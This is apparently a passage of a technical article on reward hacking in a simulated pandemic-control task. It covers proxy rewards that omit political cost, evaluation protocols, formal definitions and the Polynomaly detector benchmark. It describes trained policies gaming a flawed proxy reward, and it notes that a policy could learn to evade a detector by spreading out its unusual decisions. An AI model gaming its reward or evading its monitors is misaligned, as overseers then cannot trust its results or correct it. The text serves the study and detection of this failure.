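A designer who checked the proxy against ordinary government behaviour could easily miss the flaw. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people who write a reward by hand usually design it to work for some typical range of behaviour. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere.

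Many of the schedules that the pandemic reference policy imitates impose strict rules only after infections appear, so they probably produce few days with tight restrictions and no visible epidemic. On most days, a proxy that omits the political term would therefore differ little from the true reward and would look sound. But training can lead a policy to produce the unusual days on which the term matters most.

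### Finding the weights

Experimenters choose the weights in these rewards. Few officials could say offhand whether political cost deserves a weight of 0.5 or 10, but they might find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use such comparisons to build rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and driving.

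The method starts with a structured conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, which produces a short list of measurable features with a plausible range for each. It then makes up pairs of outcomes within those ranges and collects a preference for each pair. It selects pairs on which the reward functions still under consideration differ most. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. The preferences determine the weights, and no policy has to run in the simulator to obtain them.

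Even one answer narrows down the weights. Suppose an official looks at the two invented policies above and prefers late restriction. (This pair differs in three features, so the method itself would not use it.) The preference implies

$$7w_P > 3w_H + w_E$$

where w_P, w_H and w_E are the weights on political, health and economic cost. Late restriction saves seven points of political cost, and to this official that must be worth more than three points of health and one of economic cost. If the health and economic weights are both 1, the political weight must be above 4/7, the threshold found earlier.

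People do not always answer consistently, and a common model of their answers allows for this. It sets the probability of choosing the late policy at

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_{\text{late}} - R_{\text{early}})}}$$

With all weights at 1, the difference in true return is 3, so the official would choose the late policy about 95% of the time. The official's answers should be more consistent when the difference is larger.

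Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues check a finished reward by ranking 500 simulated runs by that reward and by the true one, then measuring how well the two rankings agree. The early and late policies above would count as a disagreement between the proxy and the true reward. The method's rewards agreed with the true reward better than those a language model wrote directly. The language model often wrote no better a reward with a very detailed description of the true reward than with no description. The comparisons in these experiments came from a known reward function or a language model, so the results do not show how well the method would work with real officials' answers.

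The method can still repeat the original omission. The paper illustrates the method with three pandemic features, which are the share of people in critical condition, the severity of the current stage and the hospital's capacity. The learned reward is a weighted sum of the features. With only those three, no number of comparisons could produce a penalty for being strict while few people are ill, because that penalty depends on two features in combination. Someone would have to propose political cost as a separate feature.

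Past government decisions can also provide comparisons. If a government could have restricted early but chose to wait, a researcher might conclude that its priorities satisfy the inequality above. With enough decisions, the researcher could estimate a full set of weights and use them as the true reward. This goes further than the reference policy, which only copies the decisions.

The inference holds only if officials knew both options, expected roughly those consequences and chose what they thought best. Early in an epidemic, a government may wait because its tests have not yet found the outbreak. A researcher who overlooked this would mistake ignorance for fear of unrest and set the political weight too high. The method also assumes that past decisions were correct, so a policy that improved on them by acting sooner could score worse.

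### Keeping the objectives separate

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) scores each policy separately on each objective, so it doesn't require choosing one set of weights before training. It looks for policies that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* produces a set of such policies for decision-makers to choose from as their priorities change. EpidemiOptim also suits this approach because it measures deaths and lost economic output separately.

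Two more invented policies show how the selection works:

| Policy | Health cost | Economic cost | Political cost | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction | 2 | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| Late restriction | 5 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Gradual restriction | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Late, then prolonged | 5 | 5 | 2 | No |

The last policy can be ruled out because late restriction is as good for health and better on the other two measures. Each of the remaining three is better than the others in some respect, so choosing among them requires deciding what matters more.

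A simple way to search for such a set is to train one policy for each of many combinations of weights, but this can miss some options. For example, gradual restriction is Pareto-optimal, yet no weighted sum of the three costs ranks it first. It beats late restriction only if the health weight is more than four times the political weight, and it beats early restriction only if the health weight is less than one and a half times the political weight. A government that wanted to avoid both a high health cost and a high political cost might still choose it.

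Keeping the objectives separate removes the risk of choosing the wrong weights in advance, but it does not help when an objective is missing. If the search covers only health and economic cost, early restriction scores 2 and 3, and late restriction scores 5 and 4. Early restriction is better on both, so the search shows decision-makers only that policy and discards the others in the table, including the one that the true reward ranks first.

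With political cost included, the search keeps both early and late restriction, but it does not determine which one the designers would want. Before experimenters can test a policy for reward hacking, they have to choose a set of weights, or at least a minimum acceptable result on each objective, by which to judge whether it has failed.

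## Scoring a policy against the true reward

Once experimenters have specified a true reward, they can calculate how much of it any policy earns, but that figure means little by itself. Laidlaw and colleagues report that policies trained on the pandemic proxy earn a true return of about −30. This could be because the proxy is flawed, the training failed, or the epidemic was too severe for any policy to do well. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters compare the policy with two others.

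### The three-arm protocol

The full test has three arms: a policy trained on the proxy, a policy trained on the true reward, and a reference policy.

1. Fix the simulator, the two rewards, the length of a run and the discount factor.
2. Train one policy on the proxy reward.
3. Train another on the true reward, with the same algorithm, network size, starting weights and number of steps.
4. Choose a reference policy, such as a network that copies past government decisions.
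5. Repeat the training in steps 2 and 3 with several random seeds.
6. Run every policy many times in the simulator and calculate both rewards for each run.
7. Average the runs of each policy and compare the arms on the true reward.

An evaluation needs repeated training runs as well as repeated rollouts. Thirty-two rollouts of one policy can measure its performance quite precisely, but they can't show whether a second training run would have produced a similar policy.

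In the simpler original protocol, Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, all trained on the proxy, so they could not tell how much a policy trained on the true reward would have earned.

The arms have to share the same set-up because its details can change the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a discount factor of 0.99, taken from Laidlaw and colleagues. At that rate, the last day of a 192-day run counts only about 15% as much as the first, so a second wave that begins near the end lowers a policy's discounted return only slightly.

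Whether training leads to reward hacking can also depend on the policy's starting weights. In another task that both papers use, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains this robot from random weights because training from the reference policy did not lead to reward hacking.

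### What each comparison shows

For the pandemic task, Laidlaw and colleagues report these true returns:

| Arm | Median true return | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −12.26 | 0.00 |
| Trained on the proxy | −29.57 | 6.86 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | 0.83 |

The reference policy shows no spread, presumably because it is a single fixed policy that the seeds do not retrain.

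Comparing the proxy-trained policy with the reference policy, which the simulated town already had, shows whether optimising the proxy did harm. Here it did, and the town would have been better off keeping the reference policy. Comparing the proxy-trained policy with the one trained on the true reward shows how much using the wrong reward lowered the score, because nothing else about the training differs. Here the difference is 26.92 points.

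The policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65, well above the reference, which also shows that the training method can find a good policy when given the right reward. If it had scored −28, training would have produced a bad policy with either reward, and the proxy could explain very little of the damage.

Both policies should also be compared on the proxy reward. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher on both rewards, the proxy-trained policy has not maximised the proxy reward, and longer training might also improve its true score.

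Laidlaw and colleagues include a policy trained on the true reward as an upper bound on performance, but its score is only the best that one training method found. In their tomato task, a policy trained on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy scored 9.17, higher than the 8.54 scored by the policy trained on the true reward. They left this comparison out of a chatbot task, where a large learned model of human preferences served as the true reward, because a policy trained on that model for long enough could learn to exploit it too. A pandemic policy trained on the true reward could likewise exploit a mistake in the reward formula, and its high score would not reveal the problem.

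### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

The three arms supply the numbers, but researchers disagree about which result should count as a failure. Their definitions are easier to compare with the help of the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\right], \qquad J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

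The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the policy is in state *s* and takes action *a*, and 0 otherwise. In the second equation, a policy's return is the average reward over the state-action pairs it visits, weighted by how often it visits them.

Laidlaw and colleagues write their requirement that a proxy correlate with the true reward under the reference policy as

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{R_{\text{proxy}}-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{proxy}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{true}}-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right]>0$$

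Each σ is the standard deviation of a reward over the situations the reference policy visits. This condition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. A policy trained to maximise that reward would score very badly on the true reward.

Their test for reward hacking, which compares the optimised policy with the reference, is then

$$J(\pi,R_{\text{true}})<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})$$

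A proxy can meet the correlation requirement and still lead to reward hacking, as an invented example with four kinds of day shows. The true reward in this example subtracts six extra points for strict rules when few people are ill.

| Kind of day | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy: days in ten | Proxy-trained policy: days in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, few ill | −1 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
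| Open, many ill | −5 | −5 | 2 | 0 |
| Strict, many ill | −6 | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| Strict, few ill | −2 | −8 | 1 | 6 |

Under the reference policy, the two rewards agree on nine days out of ten and have a correlation of about 0.73. Training raises the average proxy reward from −2.9 to −1.6 because the trained policy avoids days with many ill people. But the average true reward falls from −3.5 to −5.2, because the trained policy spends most of its time in the one situation where the rewards differ.

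The correlation under the trained policy would not reveal this. That policy produces only two kinds of day, open and strict, and open days score higher on both rewards, so the correlation is 1. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards across 30 rollouts of a trained policy and found reward hacking alongside positive correlations in most of their tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking uses the correlation only under the reference policy, so it does not require the correlation to break down after training, although they describe it as doing so.

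### Misspecified rewards

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also uses a more demanding standard. It calls a reward *misspecified* if the best policy for that reward earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward:

$$J(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}},R_{\text{true}})<J(\pi^*_{\text{true}},R_{\text{true}})$$

Here π* means an optimal policy. The reference policy plays no part, and any loss counts, however small.

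Suppose a new pandemic proxy produced a policy with a true return of −8. This policy would beat the reference policy's −12.26, so it would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But it would fall 5.35 points short of the −2.65 that a policy trained on the true reward can earn. If no optimal policy for the new proxy can earn a true return above −8, the proxy is misspecified.

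Nobody can calculate an optimal policy for the simulated town, so experimenters have to use trained ones instead. A score of −8 could therefore come from a flawed proxy or from unfinished training on a sound one. The true-reward arm makes unfinished training a less likely explanation, and a high proxy return makes it even less likely.

The two standards suit different decisions. A government choosing between the new policy and its existing practice needs to know whether the new one is better, and −8 is better than −12.26. Someone deciding whether to keep working on the reward needs to know how much the policy could still improve. Almost any hand-written proxy for a complicated goal will be misspecified, so calling it that is not very informative without the size of the loss. A policy can easily avoid counting as reward hacking if the reference policy is weak.

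### Unhackable rewards

The strictest of the three standards concerns every policy that training might pass through, including bad ones. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are any two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J(\pi_1,R_{\text{proxy}})<J(\pi_2,R_{\text{proxy}})\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_1,R_{\text{true}})>J(\pi_2,R_{\text{true}})$$

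If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. The pandemic rewards are hackable if the town's options include policies like the early and late restrictions described above, which the proxy and the true reward ranked in opposite orders. They are also hackable if the policy that scores −8 earns more proxy reward than the policy trained on the true reward, because the two rewards then rank those policies in opposite orders too.

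A proxy reward can leave out part of the true reward and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen's one point is never enough to reverse the proxy's ranking of two policies. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much under the true reward.

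This works because the robot has only eight possible plans. If every policy is available, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. To see why, suppose the two rewards agree on the best and worst policies, and both are rescaled so that the worst earns 0 and the best earns 10. Suppose also that a third policy earns 6 on the proxy and 5 on the true reward.

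A government could also toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability 0.55 and the worst policy otherwise. This mixture earns 5.5 on both rewards. It scores lower than the third policy on the proxy and higher on the true reward, so the rewards are hackable. The same construction works for any policy that earns different amounts on the two rescaled rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that choose actions from the current state alone, without an initial coin toss. Excluding policies that do badly on the proxy does not change the result. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this standard too restrictive to describe realistic proxies.

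Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which applies a similar definition to inaccurate simulators, corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, any reward that distinguishes between the policies must rank them in order from one end of the line to the other, so two such rewards give either the same ranking or exactly opposite rankings.

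The standard is simpler when an experimenter compares only the proxy-trained policy and the reference, because two policies always lie on a line. If the trained policy earns more proxy reward, the rewards are hackable on this pair exactly when it earns less true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this two-policy version to prove, under idealised assumptions, that its repaired reward becomes unhackable, so the proof covers only those two policies.

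Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts two rewards as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training never comes near those policies. They suggest ignoring reversals that change the true return by less than some margin, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. The definition is most useful as a warning about a proxy before training. An experimenter still has to run a particular policy to find out whether it has gone wrong.

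### The pandemic results on a common scale

Raw returns are hard to interpret because their size depends on the weights in the reward and the length of the run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore rescales them so that the reference policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the true reward scores 1:

$$N(\pi)=\frac{J(\pi,R_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})}{J(\pi_{\text{true-trained}},R_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})}$$

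A negative score means the policy did worse than the reference, and a score between 0 and 1 is the share of the available improvement it achieved. The invented policy with a return of −8 scores 4.26/9.61, or about 0.44.

For the policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the proxy, the calculation is

$$N=\frac{-29.57-(-12.26)}{-2.65-(-12.26)}=\frac{-17.31}{9.61}\approx-1.8$$

Training on the proxy therefore lowered the score 1.8 times as much as training on the true reward raised it. Scores varied considerably across seeds, but a policy one standard deviation better than the median would still score about −1.1.

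The plots in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cut off scores below −1 and above 1, though an appendix gives the full returns. On such a plot, the pandemic policy's score of −1.8 would appear as −1. The same arithmetic gives about −18 for the proxy-trained policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin task and about −41 for the one in their traffic task, and both would also appear as −1. A reader could see that all three policies did worse than the reference, but not that the pandemic policy's loss was by far the smallest relative to the available gain.

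Capping scores at 1 can also hide that the supposed upper bound was too low. The tomato-watering policy that beat the true-reward arm, for example, would score about 1.2 without the cap.

Cutting off scores before averaging them is worse than doing so afterwards, because it changes the average itself. If three seeds score 0.9, 0.9 and −5, their average is about −1.1. Replacing −5 with −1 first raises the average to about 0.3, which looks like an improvement on the reference. A median would hide the bad seed, so experimenters should show each seed's score alongside any summary.

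Normalised scores also become unstable when the true-reward arm barely beats the reference, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If the true-reward arm does worse than the reference, policies that beat the reference receive negative scores. Reporting the three raw returns next to the normalised score lets readers spot both problems.

### Breaking down the total

Policies that fail in different ways can have the same true return, so even an accurate total does not show what a policy did. The early restriction policy in the previous section had a health cost of 2, an economic cost of 3 and a political cost of 8, for a true return of −13. A policy that let the hospital overflow might have costs of 8, 4 and 1, which also add up to a true return of −13. Their proxy returns, which leave out the political cost, are −5 and −12. The early policy did well on the proxy reward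 it was trained on, so fixing it requires a better reward. The overflow policy did badly even on that reward, so fixing it probably requires better training.

Pan and colleagues plotted intensive-care use and the stage of restrictions separately. These plots showed that public health and the economy both did well under their larger network, which the fall in the true return alone could not have shown.

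A useful breakdown starts with the real number of infections. For intensive-care use, it needs the peak or the number of days over capacity as well as the average. A hospital that has five intensive-care patients throughout six months has the same average as one that has 30 for the first month and none for the next five, but if each has 10 beds, only the second would be overwhelmed.

Days at each stage are most informative when the experimenter also breaks them down by hospital occupancy, because the political cost concerns strict rules without visible illness. This would also show whether the policy restricts early or keeps restrictions high while infections are low, which are the two published descriptions of the pandemic failure. The number of stage changes shows whether a moderate average stage came from steady rules or from repeated closing and reopening.

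Experimenters should report these quantities as numbers of people and days, before applying any weights. A reader who thinks the political penalty is too large can then recalculate the return with a smaller one. Readers can't do this from the median of −29.57 because they can't tell how much of the loss came from the political penalty. Experimenters should also report the parts as means, since the medians of the parts may not add up to the median of the total.

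## What policies trained on the proxy reward did, and which detectors noticed

Most of the evidence about how proxy-trained policies behave in the simulated town comes from Pan and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Of the two flawed rewards they tested on the pandemic task, only the one that left out political cost caused the true reward to fall as the networks grew, and it fell suddenly.

### Larger networks

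PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, and Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of both networks. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest, depending on the task. The policy and critic were always the same size, so the experiment cannot show which one's size mattered.

The paper plots its results as points and gives no table of returns. The only pandemic network whose size it states in the text is a policy with two hidden layers of 16 units each. The authors considered this policy small enough to be safe and later used it as a benchmark for the others.

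The finding that underweighting health did no harm rests on a comparison between small and large networks trained on the same proxy. The true reward would also not fall from small to large networks if all of them did equally badly. Ruling that out would have required comparing them with a policy trained on the true reward.

When the proxy reward omitted political cost, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The change came at a particular network size. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, meaning that as the policy becomes more capable, its behaviour changes suddenly and its true reward falls sharply. They found phase transitions in four of their nine pairs of proxy and true rewards.

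A gradual improvement in skill can produce a sudden change like this. In the invented example above, where a missing term reversed the ranking of two policies, early restriction earned −5 on the proxy and −13 on the true reward, and late restriction earned −9 and −10. Suppose restricting early takes skill, because the policy has to act on a handful of positive tests, and a less skilled policy also closes the town for false alarms. Those closures add an economic cost to early restriction, and that cost shrinks as the network grows.

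| Cost of false alarms | Better choice on the proxy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Late restriction | −9 | −10 |
| 4.1 | Late restriction | −9 | −10 |
| 3.9 | Early restriction | −8.9 | −16.9 |
| 0 | Early restriction | −5 | −13 |

Between the second and third rows, the network improves only slightly and the proxy return rises by 0.1, but the true return falls by 6.9 because the policy has switched to a different strategy. In the real experiments, the proxy reward also rose quickly at the threshold, which this example does not reproduce. In both cases, someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends cannot catch every instance of reward hacking.

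If each size had only one training run, a single odd run could also look like a threshold. Repeated runs at sizes just above and below the change would strengthen the evidence.

### What the larger policy did

The larger policy restricted sooner than the smaller one and still kept both intensive-care use and the average stage low.

The SEIR example of a town of 1,000 people shows how this can happen. Without restrictions, infections grow by about 0.116 a day (as a continuous rate), so they double every six days. If strict rules cut transmission by 80%, the same growth formula gives a rate of −0.059 a day, so infections shrink about half as fast as they grew. Each day of delay therefore takes about two days of strict rules to undo. A government that waits 12 days has four times as many infections and needs about 24 extra days of strict rules to return to the level at which it could have acted.

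### Failure or good public health?

The larger policy better meets the original aims of Kompella and colleagues, which were to limit economic damage without overwhelming the hospitals. It also does better on both of the main things that the proxy measures, so only the political term can make it score worse than the smaller policy. Without that term there would be no failure, even though every rollout would be the same.

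The argument for including the term is reasonable but has little support. Pan and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Boettke and Powell on the political economy of the pandemic, and claim only that restrictions without clear signs of infection *may* provoke unrest. They do not measure unrest, and the simulation does not include protests.

The form of the term matters as well as its weight. Suppose one government imposes stage 4 early and another imposes it late, in a town whose hospital can take 10 critically ill patients. The numbers are invented:

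| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Days at stage 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Critically ill people on those days | 1 | 9 |
| Political cost if people resent strict rules while the hospital is empty | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 |
| Political cost if people resent every strict day equally | 10 | 25 |

The third row uses the illustrative formula given earlier, in which the political cost of restrictions falls as the hospital fills, so restricting early has a high political cost. If people mainly resent how long restrictions last, restricting early is better for health, the economy and politics. Both accounts of public opinion are plausible, and the benchmark uses the first.

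*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* later describes a policy that keeps restrictions high even at low infection rates, which would be harder to defend on public health grounds. This description also does not fit the larger policy of 2022, which had a low average stage of restrictions. Either the description is imprecise, or the policies in later experiments failed in a different way, possibly encouraged by a reward that weighted infections much more heavily than the stage of restrictions. A plot of stage against hospital occupancy for the later policies would show which explanation is right.

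### Better information, slightly lower true reward

A larger network or better information can make a policy more capable. Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing in the simulator, which gave the policy more accurate information about the epidemic. The proxy reward stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

Raising the rate from the original 2% a day to 10% would raise the chance of finding someone who is infectious for six days without symptoms from about 11% to about 47%. Detecting an outbreak sooner means the policy can impose restrictions when the hospital is even emptier, and the true reward penalises such early restrictions.

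This explanation is incomplete, because better information should also help a policy earn more proxy reward. The policy may already have been close to the best proxy return it could reach, or earlier restrictions may have prevented some infections but added about as much in economic cost. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities, and the paper reports only that the true reward tends to fall, so this result is weaker evidence than the one on network size. If the result holds up, improving a city's testing could make a badly specified controller perform slightly worse.

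In the pandemic task, they varied only two capabilities, network size and testing. They studied longer training in an Atari game and finer control of the actions in a traffic task. With a second pair of rewards for the Atari game, larger networks earned more of both, so greater capability does not always lead to reward hacking.

### Why the correlation stayed positive

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward, as it did with the pandemic policies. Pan and colleagues compared two versions of each policy, one from the first 1% of training and the one that earned the most proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between its proxy and true returns. The correlation was lower after training but still high in most cases. It was negative in only one of the environments they tested, a traffic task.

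The two findings are compatible because the correlation compares runs of the *same* policy. Some runs are lucky and some are not, and a bad outbreak lowers both rewards. Reward hacking is a difference *between* policies. With three invented runs of each policy:

| Policy | Proxy returns | True returns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, restricts late | −8, −9, −10 | −9, −10, −11 | 1 |
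| Large network, restricts early | −4, −5, −6 | −12, −13, −14 | 1 |
| All six runs together | | | −0.63 |

Each policy has a constant political cost, 1 for the small network and 8 for the large one. Adding a constant does not change a correlation, so a correlation calculated from one policy's runs misses the large network's higher political cost. Pooling the runs of both policies reveals it. A correlation check on a proxy should therefore include runs from policies that behave differently, not only from the one planned for use.

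### Polynomaly: finding bad policies without the true reward

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly, in which a detector has to identify bad policies without seeing the true reward, since that reward may not be available outside a simulator. The detector receives several unknown policies and a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. It then scores each unknown policy, and worse policies should get higher scores.

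The pandemic part contains 13 policies, which are networks of different sizes trained on a reward that omits political cost. One author labeled six problematic and seven acceptable based on their average true reward over 32 rollouts, and excluded any that were ambiguous. The trusted policy is the network with two layers of 16 units.

The paper's own detectors measure how differently the two policies act:

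1. Run the unknown policy for 200 days.
2. On each day, take the situation it has reached and find the probability that each policy would raise, keep or lower the stage.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Repeat for 32 rollouts, which gives 6,400 distances, and summarise them as one score.

For step 3 they try two measures. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the measures are

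$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad H(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\right)^2$$

The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The second is what the paper calls the Hellinger distance, although most textbooks use that name for its square root. Both are zero when the policies agree completely. Suppose the trusted policy would keep the stage with probability 0.8 and raise or lower it with probability 0.1 each, while the unknown policy would raise it with probability 0.8 and keep or lower it with probability 0.1 each. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then 0.31, with a maximum of 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.33, with a maximum of 1.

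Step 4 uses either the mean of the distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The choice matters a great deal in the pandemic task because a policy needs only four unusual decisions to take the town from no restrictions to the strictest stage. If a policy differs from the trusted policy by 0.33 on those four days and agrees on the other 196, its mean distance is 0.007 and its range is 0.33. A harmless policy that differs by 0.05 every day has a mean of 0.05 and a range of zero. The mean therefore ranks the harmless policy as more suspicious, while the range correctly ranks it as less suspicious.

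The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, political cost missing | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |
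| Traffic merge, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic merge, limited scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merge, speed replaces commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The range of Hellinger distances is the best of the three detectors in the pandemic task and the worst in three of the four traffic tasks. Averaged over all five tasks, the detectors score about 68%, 72% and 73%. Nobody could have known in advance to use the range for the pandemic task, and a real application would have no labels to show which detector was working.

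### How much 42 comparisons can show

Pairing each of the six problematic policies with each of the seven acceptable ones gives only 42 pairs. The three pandemic scores correspond to 19, 25 and 37 pairs in the right order. A random ranking would get 21 right on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so the two detectors based on the mean are indistinguishable from guessing. The six-pair difference between them is no evidence that Hellinger distance is better than Jensen-Shannon divergence, because moving one acceptable policy from the top of the ranking to the bottom would also change the count by six.

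Luck is unlikely to explain the range detector's result. A random ranking would get at least 37 pairs right about 1% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because the range detector was the best of the three reported, and the chance that at least one of three random rankings would do that well is about 3%.

Pan and colleagues also report a second score, the highest F-1 that each detector can reach. F-1 combines the share of flagged policies that are really problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. In a collection this small, one can work backwards from it to the actual counts:

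| Detector | Highest F-1 | Problematic policies flagged | Acceptable policies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen-Shannon | 0.706 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
| Mean Hellinger | 0.750 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| Range of Hellinger | 0.923 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Flagging everything | 0.632 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |

At its best setting, the range detector catches every problematic policy and raises one false alarm. Together with the AUROC, this implies that all five of its wrongly ordered pairs involve the same acceptable policy, which scored higher than five of the six problematic ones. If the author had classed that policy as ambiguous or problematic, the detector's AUROC would have been 100%.

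The F-1 scores are also optimistic because they are calculated with the cut-off that works best once the labels are known. A city with one trusted policy and no examples of bad ones couldn't tune the cut-off this way, and could do much worse with the same detector.

The trusted policy is only acceptable, so any policy that improves on it must act differently at some point. Distance from the trusted policy shows that a policy is unusual, but not whether the difference is good or bad, and more data would not change this. Every policy in the pandemic collection was trained on the flawed proxy, so the benchmark does not test whether a detector would flag an excellent policy trained on the true reward.

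These policies also had no incentive to avoid detection. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to discourage bad behaviour, but warn that the policy would then optimise against the detector. A policy penalised for the range of its distances could learn to raise the stage through many slightly unusual decisions instead of four very unusual ones.

### Later detectors

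The most relevant later test is in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the first version of *Correlated Proxies*. It compares two policies by the actions they choose and by the situations they reach (their occupancy measures). In the pandemic task, the difference in actions identified reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82, and the difference in occupancy measures with one of 0.94.

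Small differences in action can add up to large differences in outcome, which would explain the gap. Suppose the trusted policy raises the stage with probability 5% each day and lowers it with probability 10%, and an unknown policy does the reverse. Their daily choices are nearly the same, with a Hellinger distance (by the formula above) of only 0.009. But in the long run the trusted policy spends about 10% of its days at stages 3 and 4, and the unknown policy spends about 77%. The same formula applied to the time spent at each stage gives 0.35, about 40 times as much.

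Laidlaw and colleagues point out another weakness of comparing actions. A trusted policy that learned from human decisions may act strangely in situations that people never produced. If the unknown policy has closed a town with almost no infections, the action the trusted policy would choose next may be of little use for comparison.

A policy with a low occupancy score visits nearly the same situations as the trusted policy and acts in nearly the same way there, so its true return cannot be much worse. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, the true returns of the two policies cannot differ by more than the total difference between their occupancy measures, whatever the true reward is. A policy with a high score could be much worse or much better. Nobody can calculate these measures exactly for the simulated town, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate them by training another network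 to distinguish the two policies' situations. The guarantee for low scores is therefore only as reliable as that approximation.

The figures of 0.82 and 0.94 are not directly comparable with Polynomaly's, so they don't show that detection improved. They come from segments of training runs, whereas Polynomaly's come from the 13 policies of 2022, and they count a segment as reward hacking if it earns more proxy reward and less true reward than the safe policy. The policies also differ. The later version of the paper used a pandemic policy with two layers of 128 units, eight times as wide as Polynomaly's trusted policy, and reports tuning the training settings partly so that reward hacking would occur. Blatant hacking should be easier to detect than a borderline case. A fair comparison would run the occupancy detector on the original 13 policies.

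Published results of running a 2025 or 2026 detector on the pandemic policies are hard to find and may not exist. Recent work on this simulator, including *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tries to prevent reward hacking instead of detecting it. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes detectors for reinforcement learning. One of them tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over windows of 50 time steps. It needs the true reward, which Polynomaly does not provide, and the positive correlations that Pan and colleagues found suggest that it could miss the pandemic failure even with that information. Another looks for spikes and other anomalies in the reward as signs of tampering. The early-restricting policy earns its reward without tampering, so there may be no anomaly to find.

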